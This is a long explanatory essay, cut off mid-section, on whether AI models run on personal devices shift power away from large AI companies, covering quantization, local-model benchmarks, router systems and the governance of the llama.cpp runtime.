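# Does on-device AI counter the concentration of power over intelligence?

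## What on-device AI is and what it is said to change

On-device AI, or local AI, is artificial intelligence that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop. Most people instead use AI through an app such as ChatGPT, which sends their question to a data center, where a company's computers produce the answer. Since 2023, useful language models (programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next) have become small enough to run on consumer machines without a connection to a company's servers. Many of the people who build and promote local models think they move control over AI from a few large firms to everyone who owns a computer.

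### From training to the user's device

A developer trains a language model once, and people then run it millions of times. During training, the developer's computers pass an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its guesses about the next word. Jay Stanley's *Open vs. Closed* (2025), one of four essays on AI and power for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes weights as measures of how strongly words go together. In an example from Stanley's *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025), a model might learn to give "amazing" a 30% chance of following the words "That movie was really", "terrible" 28% and "disappointing" 3%.

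Training is the expensive part of building and using a model. Stanley puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at $100 million. Running the finished model (inference) requires only a copy of the weights, a program to load them (the runtime) and a machine with enough memory. When a company hosts the model, the weights stay on its servers, and users must send every question there. When the weights are on the user's device, questions stay there too, and the model works without an internet connection. It also keeps working if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. Inference does not change the weights, so a local model's built-in knowledge is not updated until somebody replaces the file.

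The main obstacle is memory. To produce each piece of text, the processor must read billions of weights from memory. In many local uses, moving the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of the open-source runtime llama.cpp. Shrinking the weights therefore makes the model run faster as well as fit in less memory.

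Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. When Willison (2023), a software developer, quantized the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA on a MacBook, the file came to about 4 gigabytes. The rounding lowers quality somewhat, though often surprisingly little, as Stanley reports.

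Distillation makes a smaller model from the start. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student can learn the teacher's percentages for "That movie was really" directly instead of working them out from huge amounts of raw text. Stanley's example is TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller and 9.4 times faster than its teacher and performs more than 96% as well. Distillation still depends on somebody training the teacher first.

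Developers can also split a model into parts and use only some of them for each piece of output. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion at a time, called its active parameters. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a study of how efficiently local models run, counts a model as local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters. Splitting a model this way reduces computation but not storage, because a device running V3 must still hold all 671 billion weights, which take more than 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

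The weights reach the user in one of two ways. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. DeepSeek, for instance, released its weights with a permissive license and a detailed account of its training methods, but not its training data, so users can run, copy and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Other models come built into a phone or browser. Lopez (2025), in *Local AI Needs to be the Norm*, describes an iPhone news app that summarizes articles with Apple's built-in model. The article is already on the phone, and summarizing it there requires no account with an AI company and leaves no log on anyone's server.

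### The claim at its strongest

The political case for on-device AI is as old as llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary processors. Meta's own code was written for expensive Nvidia graphics chips. In his manifesto for the project, which Lee and colleagues quote, Gerganov aimed to "bring ideas from the cloud to the device, in the hands of users". Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, written the day after llama.cpp and LLaMA were first combined, called the technology too important for a small group of companies to control entirely. Two years later, *The Local AI Rebellion*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, presented local models as a defense of the freedom to use, develop and share software.

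*Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) discusses why control of AI matters so much. George Orwell thought that some weapons, such as tanks, favor despots because they are complex and expensive, while muskets and rifles favor ordinary people. In 2022, Stanley writes, language models looked like tanks. A model on a person's own laptop looks much more like a musket. If a handful of organizations controlled the models that everyone uses, they could filter what people learn, with biases too subtle to detect. They could also refuse service to people they disliked, as credit card companies have done, and keep a record of every question.

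The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argues in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025) that AI companies have spent so much that capturing part of the labor market is one way to justify the investment. When an AI system replaces a worker, the worker's pay goes to the company that provides the system. Users also give up control, because providers retire versions that people rely on and hide much of how their models work. Moving to local, open-weight models would return some of that control and spread out the demand for electricity. Raffel concedes that this move would not by itself save anybody's job, since an employer could still give the work to a cheap AI worker.

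The proposal goes further by giving each person a model tuned to their own voice, tastes and habits, which an employer could get only by hiring that person. This is the most ambitious version of the claim, because it would change who earns the money as well as who runs the software, but it is also the least secure. Raffel notes that it needs a way to prevent theft of the models. It would also need protection from employers, who already hold years of their workers' emails and documents and could train similar models on them.

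Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, published by the Brookings Institution, compares AI to the personal computer. People once reached mainframes through terminals that could do nothing on their own. Then processing moved to the desk, and users built things that the mainframes' owners had not planned. Ahn expects the same of AI, and also argues that variety among models is safer. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one blind spot could lead them all to make the same mistake at once, whereas firms with their own adapted models would make different mistakes.

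*Intelligence per Watt* points out that personal computers spread without ever outperforming mainframes, once they were efficient enough to meet people's needs on a desktop's power supply. By the same reasoning, a local model can be weaker than a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time, normally run in a data center) and still reduce the power of the companies that run frontier models, as long as it is good enough for most of what people want done.

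Stanley names four developments that could tip the balance toward local models:

1. Progress at the frontier slows or stops, and the advantage of huge centralized models withers.
2. Small models go on becoming more efficient through techniques such as distillation and quantization.
3. Specialized models turn out to be more useful and reliable in practice than giant generalists.
4. People and companies refuse to upload sensitive material, and their demand for privacy pulls AI onto their own machines.

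Frontier models have kept improving quickly since Stanley wrote in August 2025, so the slowdown has not happened, but the other three developments do not depend on it. A person who wants help sorting private letters does not need a better model in a data center once a laptop can do the sorting. Efficiency matters most of the four, since few people will use a local model that does the job badly, even if it is specialized and private.

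### Who does the work?

Stanley also cites the best-known objection, that people do not want to run their own servers. It comes from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, who applied it in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) to enthusiasts and software companies as well as the general public. The early web was built on the assumption that everyone would run a web server and a mail server. Almost nobody wanted to, and the companies that offered to do it for them grew large.

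Haldar, in *The case against local LLMs*, attributes this to the labor that comes with the control advocates of decentralization want: owners have to configure their systems, update them and patch security holes. Factories once generated their own electricity, then switched to the grid. Haldar, who runs local models for pleasure, also doubts that they save money. An Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory sold for $8,549, and Haldar bets that a year of constant use of a hosted model would cost a fraction of that. Haldar acknowledges not having measured this, and the comparison leaves out people who already own a suitable laptop. The point about labor is harder to dismiss. Raffel, who wants local models to succeed, lists what a newcomer has to work out: which models fit the machine, which of those best balances speed and accuracy, which quantized version to take, and which runtime to use.

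Built-in models are one reply to this objection. Users of Lopez's news reader don't configure anything, because Apple has done that work. But Apple has also chosen the model, so the objection still applies in another form, because people who leave the work to a company tend to leave the decisions to it too.

The other reply is that everyone can benefit even if only a few people do the work. Stanley calls the ability to run one's own email server an escape valve, and the programmer André Staltz titled his reply to Signal's founder, Moxie, *Some people want to run their own servers*. Moxie thinks this argument is too simple. After the marketplace OpenSea removed a digital collectible that Moxie had made, the item also vanished from Moxie's own wallet software. The public record of ownership still existed, but the wallet relied on OpenSea for what it displayed. The ability to leave a platform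 is worth little if everything people look at still passes through it.

Local AI is less exposed to this than email or digital collectibles are. An email needs a recipient, who probably uses Gmail, but someone who has a language model's weights and a working runtime gets the same answers whatever other people use.

### Privacy, bargaining power and the spread of capability

People who say that local AI "decentralizes" intelligence may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

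The most modest and best-supported claim for on-device AI is that it gives the owner privacy and continuity. Material that never leaves the device cannot leak from a provider's server, and a model on the device keeps working when the network fails. *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, gives the example of a field worker who needs to look up guidance where the connection is weak. In 2024, 83% of city dwellers and 48% of rural people used the internet, so an assistant that works offline may be the only dependable one for a large part of the world. These benefits follow almost directly from running the model on the device, provided that the app around it does not send the data elsewhere.

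On-device AI is said to give customers bargaining power over AI suppliers. *Running open LLM models* (2025), by the British civic technology charity mySociety, lists concerns about building on a closed model: the model may disappear, its price may change, and leaving may be hard. A supplier that knows its customers have a usable alternative may treat them better, even if few of them leave. There is some sign of such pressure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to cheaper Chinese models. It also cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and under 50 cents on DeepSeek.

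*State of AI* (2026) found evidence against this in traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more, and the study concludes that closed providers keep their pricing power for the most important work. But this figure comes from comparing different models, and cheap ones may attract little use because they are weaker. It does not show what one provider's customers would do if that provider doubled its prices. Both studies also mostly concern models in data centers, so they are evidence about open weights in general, and about local AI only where the alternative is small enough to run at home.

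The largest claim is that on-device AI could let many more people and institutions shape AI as well as use it. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) predicts that local models will bring "broader agency over model selection, adaptation, and governance", especially to schools and civic groups that could never afford to host a frontier model. Lee and colleagues are more guarded, writing that local inference "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling". More people can run and adapt models, but few have the money to build a new one from scratch, and a distilled model inherits what the developer of its teacher model chose to put in.

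On-device AI can protect privacy without spreading power over intelligence. If every phone ran the same offline model from the same company, people's questions would stay on their phones and no outage would stop the service. Yet one company would have decided what billions of people's assistants know, what they refuse to discuss and how they describe a disputed election. Of the powers on Stanley's list, the company would have lost the power to watch its users and much of its power to shut them out, but it would have kept the power to filter, because the filter would be built into the model's weights. Stanley goes too far in expecting local models to end censorship as well. *Open vs. Closed* itself reports that DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download, suppress topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Even Ahn, one of the more hopeful writers on personal AI, describes an arrangement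 in which "core capabilities remain centrally trained" and only personalization happens on the device.

### Five control points and three questions

Whether local AI spreads power therefore depends on more than where the computing happens. At several places in the supply of AI, one party can decide what others may do. Five of these control points matter most:

- **Training:** what goes into the model, and who can afford to make one.
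- **Updates:** when the model changes, and when it disappears.
- **Distribution:** how the model reaches people, and on what terms.
- **Hardware:** who makes, owns and allocates the machines that run it.
- **Content:** what the model will and will not say.

We can tell who holds power at each of them by asking three questions: who decides, whether the device's owner can refuse the decision and carry on as before, and whether the owner can switch to another supplier without losing too much money, time or quality, or leaving too much behind. In practice, an owner may be able to refuse but not switch. For example, someone with an old model file on a laptop can ignore an update for years and still have no better model to move to.

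An ordinary cloud chatbot gives the baseline. Its user owns a device too, but the device only displays the answers.

| Control point | Who decides | Can the user refuse? | Can the user switch at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The provider | No | Yes, to a model that another large developer trained |
| Updates | The provider | No; a retired version is gone | Easily for casual use, less so for a business |
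| Distribution | The provider sets prices, usage limits and access rules | No | Yes, while a rival accepts the user |
| Hardware | The provider owns or rents the machines | No | Only by changing provider |
| Content | The provider | Only within the settings it offers | Yes, to a rival with limits of its own |

The provider makes the decisions at every stage, and the user can refuse almost none of them. Lee and colleagues make the same point about businesses that use models through the cloud, where the provider's machines, model catalog, billing and rate limits shape what those businesses can build.

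A dissatisfied user can switch to a rival chatbot within a minute and loses little except the history that the old one had built up. Switching is harder for a company that has built a product on one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) attributes this to the instructions, safety checks and automated workflows that developers tune to a particular model and must partly redo for the next, even when the two models score alike on tests. Cloud users therefore already have some power to leave a provider, though nearly always for another company of the same kind. But they cannot keep a model they like, unchanged, after its provider has decided to withdraw it.

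## How much of people's AI use a local model can handle

People can replace a cloud provider with a model on their own device only if that model can handle their tasks. *Intelligence per Watt*, by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI, is the largest attempt to measure how often it can. The researchers tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters each on about a million questions, and reported that local models could answer 88.7% of them.

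That figure is for the whole collection of models, the best of which needs a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model tested on an iPhone got about 40% of its questions right.

### A million questions and a judge

About half of the questions came from WildChat, a collection of prompts people had typed into ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions on mathematics, physics, chemistry and other subjects. The researchers added 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. Every question was a single turn, so no model had to hold a conversation or use tools, and the researchers excluded any longer than 32,000 characters.

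Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For NaturalReasoning, another language model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Chat prompts had no answer key, so GPT-4o compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a request had one correct outcome, such as a sum, only correctness counted. For other requests, such as a birthday poem, GPT-4o also considered helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and creativity. It chose one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse, and the local model scored a point for any win or tie.

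Tying with Qwen3-235B doesn't mean matching the best AI of the time, since Qwen3-235B averaged 71.8% on the other three sets of questions, against 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Two poor replies can also tie. On the chat prompts, GPT-5 won or tied only 81.9% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open-weight model from the same company, reached 89.2% despite doing clearly worse than GPT-5 on everything else. Perhaps GPT-4o's judgments were biased against GPT-5's style. An explanation more favorable to local AI is that many everyday requests are too easy for GPT-5's extra ability to make a visible difference.

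### Why the total is higher than any model's score

The 88.7% is the share of questions that at least one of the local models answered correctly. If one model can answer questions 1 to 6 on a ten-question test and another can answer questions 4 to 9, each scores 60%, but together they cover 90%. Individually, the local models scored much lower than 88.7%. GPT-OSS-120B did best, averaging 71.4% across the four sets, while Qwen3-14B averaged 60.0% and Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 49.6%.

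To get that result at home, the owner would need all of the models on the machine and a program that could predict without error which of them would answer each question correctly. Luck also raises the combined score. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The local models' combined score on that test was 92.4%. Real models are far more accurate than random guessing, but a score that counts the best of 20 attempts will look good even when the individual attempts are weak.

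This also explains why the local models together beat the frontier models on three of the four sets, for example by 88.3% to 82.9% on NaturalReasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they chose from more than 20 local models but only three frontier ones. The frontier score on each set is identical to that of the best single closed model, so only the local side seems to have gained from picking a model for each question.

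The study also gives a lower total of 80.7% in a table that breaks the questions down by occupation. In that table, at least one local model could answer 98.4% of the WildChat questions and 63.0% of the NaturalReasoning questions. The researchers use the 80.7% figure when they simulate a system that splits work between devices and the cloud. The 63.0% is hard to reconcile with the 88.3% reported elsewhere for the same set of questions, so the headline figure is best treated as optimistic.

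Comparing individual models is fairer, and local AI still does better than might be expected. GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 72% across the four sets, compared with 80.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the frontier models. The two were nearly level on chat, but on NaturalReasoning GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.0% to GPT-5's 82.9%. Results also varied by subject. Local models together covered more than 93% of questions in creative fields but only 60% in architecture and engineering.

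The best local model answered 23.2% of the questions in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The hardware also grew, from a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory to an Apple desktop with 128, but most of the improvement would remain on the 2023 card. Qwen3-32B, whose weights would fit on that card at 4 bits each, scored 69.5% in the same study. Quantization would take a few points off that score, and the model would run slowly because it uses all 32 billion parameters at once.

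### Accuracy per watt

The researchers wanted to know what local answers cost in electricity as well as how good they are. Their metric is simple:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

GPT-OSS-120B on the Apple desktop scored 0.00418 in accuracy per watt, which at 71.3% accuracy implies a power draw of about 171 watts. The best pairing of model and hardware in 2023 scored 0.00079, with 23.2% accuracy at about 293 watts. Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years because accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and power draw fell by a factor of 1.7.

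This metric doesn't account for time, so a slow device can score well. Running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, the iPhone drew 9.5 watts and scored seven times as much per watt as the Apple desktop, but it took an average of 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for the desktop. The researchers therefore also divide accuracy by energy, which is power multiplied by time. The phone still beat the desktop on that measure, but only by a factor of two.

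Data-center chips are more efficient than the Apple desktop. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the desktop and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per unit of energy. SambaNova's chip delivered up to 7.4 times as much accuracy per unit of energy.

Those comparisons make the desktop look better than it would in normal use, because each chip answered one question at a time. A data center normally answers many together (batching), so that each reading of the weights from memory serves dozens of users. The B200's accuracy per unit of energy rose by a factor of 11 to 20 when it answered 64 questions at once. A laptop with one owner rarely has that many questions to answer together. Serving many users in one place therefore makes each answer cheaper, which would push AI toward data centers even if no company were trying to concentrate it. Local AI has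 to compete on privacy and independence, or on the fact that people have already paid for their laptops.

### What fits on a phone, a laptop and a workstation

Two short calculations show what a given machine can run. The first gives the memory that the weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The second gives the highest speed at which the machine could produce text. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and the processor has to read all the active parameters from memory for each one:

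tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver each second. The phone and workstation figures below come from *Intelligence per Watt*. The laptop figure is an assumption, in line with recent thin laptops.

| Machine | Bandwidth | Model | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB phone | 60 GB/s | Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 2 GB | 30 tokens/s |
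| 16 GB laptop | 120 GB/s | Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 7 GB | 17 tokens/s |
| 128 GB workstation | 546 GB/s | GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 10 GB or less | 55 tokens/s or more |

Real speeds are lower, and the operating system, other apps and the conversation also need memory. Even so, 17 tokens a second is faster than most people read. The wait is longer when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, which can take a thousand tokens or more.

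Local models are most constrained on phones. An engineer who builds mobile AI writes in Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) that an app on an 8 GB phone cannot reliably use more than about 2 GB before the system shuts it down. Qwen3-4B's weights alone would take up all of that. Users also have to download the model, and few will bother if it is large. Phone manufacturers avoid the download by shipping a model with the phone, which gives them an advantage over independent developers.

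Smaller models can still be useful for narrow jobs. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* tested nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as extracting email addresses from a passage or marking a message as urgent. The best model, which would need about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, got 75.7% right. Cheap additional training on similar tasks raised its score by 27 points on 108 questions held back for testing. But the test's 1,085 questions were variations on only 158 originals, so the training and test questions were very alike. A clinic could perhaps train such a model to sort its messages, but shouldn't expect it to answer patients' questions.

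The 16 GB laptop can run a model that answered 60% of the questions in the Stanford study, though it would answer slightly fewer after quantization. Quantizing Qwen3-14B from 16 bits to 4 lowered its SuperGPQA score from 54.5% to 49.0%, which was still slightly higher than Qwen3-4B's score at 16 bits. It therefore makes sense to compress a larger model heavily before choosing a smaller one.

The laptop cannot hold Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, but its weights take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. GPT-OSS-120B also counts as local in the study, although its 60 GB of weights are too large for most computers people own.

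The most memory in any consumer machine the researchers tracked grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. Memory may not keep growing for everyone, because it has become expensive. Separate Concerns notes that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The claim that open models are "three months behind" refers to the best open-weight model, not to what a laptop can run. The figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which took the best open-weight model's score and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies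 may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer. Using a different combination of tests, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months.

But Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a laptop. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 1,400 GB, more than the combined memory of ten 128 GB workstations. The model also uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a launch report from a Chinese technology outlet. This is five times the Stanford study's limit for a local model.

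Open models that caught up with earlier frontier models were also large. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, and DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, matched GPT-4o that December. Most people would therefore use the best open-weight models through a hosting company. They can choose among several such companies, which is a real gain, but their questions still leave the device.

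In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a personal computer with a top gaming graphics card, then priced at under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind frontier models. It warned that the gap in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

Newer scores fit that estimate. On Epoch AI's scale, which combines many tests, the Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. By late April 2026 the leading model was GPT-5.5, at 158.2, about 13 points ahead of the Qwen model. The best open-weight models of any size were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones.

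Models that fit on a phone are further behind, though how far depends on the test. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan-4B, which is about as large a model as a phone app can hold. According to scores that Epoch AI collected, it got 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, roughly matching what OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 11 months earlier. On MMLU Pro it got 52%, close to the 50% that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had scored 20 months earlier. MMLU Pro tests broader knowledge, and a small model can store fewer facts. A lag of about two years therefore seems realistic for some of what people ask their phones, while models on a good gaming computer are probably less than a year behind on most tests.

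### Sending the hard questions to the cloud

Since local models are good at some questions and bad at others, one compromise is to answer the easy ones on the device and send the rest to a data center. A program called a router decides where each question goes.

The Stanford and Together AI researchers simulated such a system with 80.2 million questions, about a day's traffic for a large service. Four small models ran on Apple desktops and Qwen3-235B ran in the cloud. A perfect router would keep 80.7% of the questions on the desktops, using 80% less energy and costing 74% less than sending everything to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time, which the researchers consider realistic, would use 64% less energy and cost 59% less.

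These savings are weaker evidence for local AI than they seem. According to the study, they come mainly from using smaller models, which a cloud company could also run in its own data center. With batching, it might do so more cheaply than a million separate desktops could. The simulation also sends every misrouted question to the cloud, so answer quality never drops. A real router will sometimes keep a hard question on the device and return a wrong answer, and the user may have no way of telling.

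Whoever writes the router also decides which questions leave the device and which company receives them. People who install the models themselves can set the router to send nothing out, and accept worse answers. In a finished product, the manufacturer usually decides. *The AI Overkill Era* (Siegler, 2026) describes the router in Apple's new Siri, which chooses between models on the device and larger ones in Google's data centers. Siegler expects most people to want this, because picking a model for every question is tiresome. But a router sorts questions by difficulty, which is a problem for privacy because hard questions can also be sensitive. A question about a complicated medical history may be among the first to leave the device.

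### Does it matter who handles the hardest tasks?

Even if local models could answer four-fifths of what people ask, whether that would spread power depends partly on the kind of power.

Ordinary questions give AI companies the most power to watch people. The Stanford study cites a finding that 77% of ChatGPT queries ask for practical guidance, information or help with writing. People reveal their worries and politics in such questions, few of which need a frontier model. Answering them on the device would keep much of the record of people's lives from AI companies, even if every scientific problem still went to a data center.

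Economic power may still be concentrated, because the remaining fifth may be worth more than the rest. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, argues that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Once a cheap open model can do a task, the price of that task falls and the profit moves to tasks that only frontier models can do. The share of questions also doesn't reflect how much work each one involves. Asking for a recipe counts as one query, and so does asking an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) to spend the night rewriting a company's software.

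The evidence on local agents is thin. An appendix to *Intelligence per Watt* covers 245 tasks that required several steps, in a test the researchers call a sanity check. On tasks that involved typing commands into a computer, MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 37.5% on the 128 GB Apple desktop and 39.7% on eight data-center chips. It was nearly as accurate on the desktop but took about 11 times as long. On the other group of tasks, in which an assistant uses tools to find an answer, it completed 14.2% on the desktop and 16.4% on the data-center chips. The researchers tested only open models, so we can't tell from these results how far a local agent is behind the best closed ones.

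Slow progress on hard questions supports the same conclusion. Between 2023 and 2025, local models' success on the most difficult sixth of the reasoning questions rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers put a question in that group if the models of August 2025 couldn't solve it, which almost guaranteed a low score in 2025. But local models' success on the next hardest group also reached only 32%, while they handled the easier questions well.

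Siegler argues that all this matters less than people in the industry think. Frontier models are already more capable than most tasks require, and businesses have begun to notice how much they spend on them. A company might pay a few thousand dollars once for a machine that runs models locally, instead of far more per employee over the years. Siegler adds that the output still has to be good, and that the largest firms may pay for frontier AI while smaller ones settle for less. In that case, local AI would spread a useful tool widely but leave the biggest advantage with those who could already afford it.

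Local models also have a mixed effect on customers' bargaining power. They limit what a provider can charge for easy work, but customers with harder work have no local alternative. If customers with easy work left, the provider could raise prices for those who stayed.

What people ask will also change. The rise from 23.2% to 71.3% came from testing newer models on the same questions, and the chat prompts among them were what people thought worth asking a chatbot at the time. As frontier models become more capable, people ask for more, so a local model may keep getting better at those questions without covering a larger share of what people currently ask. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies running closed models could also train directly on user feedback and pull ahead, while open models take over repetitive automation. The developer of a model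 on a private laptop gets no such feedback unless the laptop's owner agrees to share it.

Owners can keep today's weights whatever happens in frontier AI, but they are less certain to get a better model. The 2025 models in the Stanford study came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and IBM, so getting their successors depends on large companies continuing to publish them.

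## llama.cpp: open software for running models at home

Most people who install their own models use the runtime llama.cpp, which Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #11*, calls "the engine under almost everything local". It is free, its license lets anyone copy and change it, and nobody can switch off a copy already on a laptop. These features make llama.cpp one of the most likely places for on-device AI to free people from large companies.

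Lee and colleagues studied three years of changes to llama.cpp and argue that running models at home takes power from cloud companies but passes much of it to chip makers, the program's core maintainers and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open models. Hugging Face has employed those maintainers since February 2026.

### From one evening's work to a company's staff

Georgi Gerganov built llama.cpp on ggml, his own library for running machine-learning models efficiently on ordinary processors. He wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening. In the accompanying notes, quoted in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026), he said he had "no idea if it works correctly" and that his goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit weights.

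Willison got the 7-billion-weight LLaMA running, and the next morning he ran the 13-billion version. That model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was roughly ten times its size, on many tests. At the time, a graphics card powerful enough to run Meta's own code cost about $1,600.

In June 2023 Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, to support the work, with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Other companies built easier-to-use apps on top of llama.cpp. Ollama downloads and starts a model with a single command, and LM Studio uses an ordinary desktop window instead of the command line. Gerganov's team mostly left making such apps to others, as Willison observes, so many people who depend on llama.cpp have probably never heard of it.

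On February 20, 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. Hugging Face promised in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) that "not much" would change, because the team would still spend all its time on the project. The license stayed the same. Lee and colleagues trace the move to ggml.ai's funding, which was enough to get started but not to pay for years of reviewing code, fixing faults and supporting new models. Joining a larger company was the easiest way to continue that work.

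The team has continued to work at the same pace since. *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) announced the first full version on November 13, 2026. Three weeks later, version 1.1.1 added support for new models from Alibaba and Amazon, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026).

### How a released model becomes a file on a laptop

Several parties have to do their work before a newly released model runs on somebody's laptop:

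1. The developer uploads the weights to a model hub, usually Hugging Face.
2. Programmers add code to llama.cpp that describes the model's design, so that the program knows how to load the weights and in what order to use them. A model with a familiar design may need little new code.
3. Somebody runs a conversion script. It reads the weights in the layout that Hugging Face uses and writes them to a GGUF file, a format that llama.cpp's developers created. A GGUF file holds the weights together with the information a program needs to interpret them.
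4. Somebody quantizes the file, often to about 4 bits per weight.
5. The user finds the file and downloads it, either directly or through an app such as Ollama.
6. The runtime loads the file and passes the arithmetic to a hardware backend, which is code written for one kind of chip. Nvidia's graphics cards use a backend called CUDA, Apple's computers use Metal, and Vulkan works on cards from several makers.

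Few users do steps 3 and 4 themselves. A post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026), lists the main suppliers of finished GGUF files: llama.cpp's own team, the company Unsloth, the LM Studio community and the uploader bartowski. These suppliers choose which models to convert and how heavily to compress them.

| Step | Who decides | What the owner can do instead |
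|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The developer, and Hugging Face as host | Get a copy from another site or person, if the model's license allows it |
| Supporting the model's design | llama.cpp's maintainers, who accept or reject code | Add the code to a private copy, or use another runtime |
| Converting and quantizing | Whoever uploads the finished file | Run the same free scripts at home |
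| Finding and downloading | Hugging Face, Ollama or LM Studio, through search and default settings | Load any GGUF file by hand |
| Running on the chip | Whoever writes the backend, and the chip maker through its drivers | Use a different backend, or the slower main processor |

Unlike a user of a cloud chatbot, the owner has an alternative at every step. But the alternatives take skill, and the defaults are convenient. Brethof AI's *llama.cpp server and web UI review* found that one command downloaded a model from Hugging Face and opened a chat page, and that this required an account only for models whose developers restrict access. The installer also picked the right backend for the reviewer's graphics card. A newcomer who can start this easily has little reason to look for models elsewhere.

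The official llama.cpp website also suggests models to beginners. In August 2026, it offered four families for a visitor's first model, made by Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. Visitors can choose a university's model instead, but somebody chose those four, and beginners will tend to start with them.

The chain can also fail in ways users don't notice. In March 2026 Gerganov, quoted by Willison, described it as fragile, partly because different parties develop its components. A user who gets a bad answer may blame the model when the fault is in the conversion or the app.

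### Who writes the code

Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 pull requests (proposed code changes) that llama.cpp's maintainers merged into the program between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes into groups based on which files were edited: hardware backends, support for particular models, conversion tools, the server and example apps, and the core of the program. A change could belong to several groups. For changes made before the code had a clear folder structure, the researchers sometimes relied on the pull requests' titles.

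Working out who had written each change was harder. The researchers first checked whether the author belonged to the project's organization on GitHub, which hosts the code. If not, they checked the author's email domain, then the employer named in the author's profile. They kept core developers in a separate group even after Hugging Face hired them.

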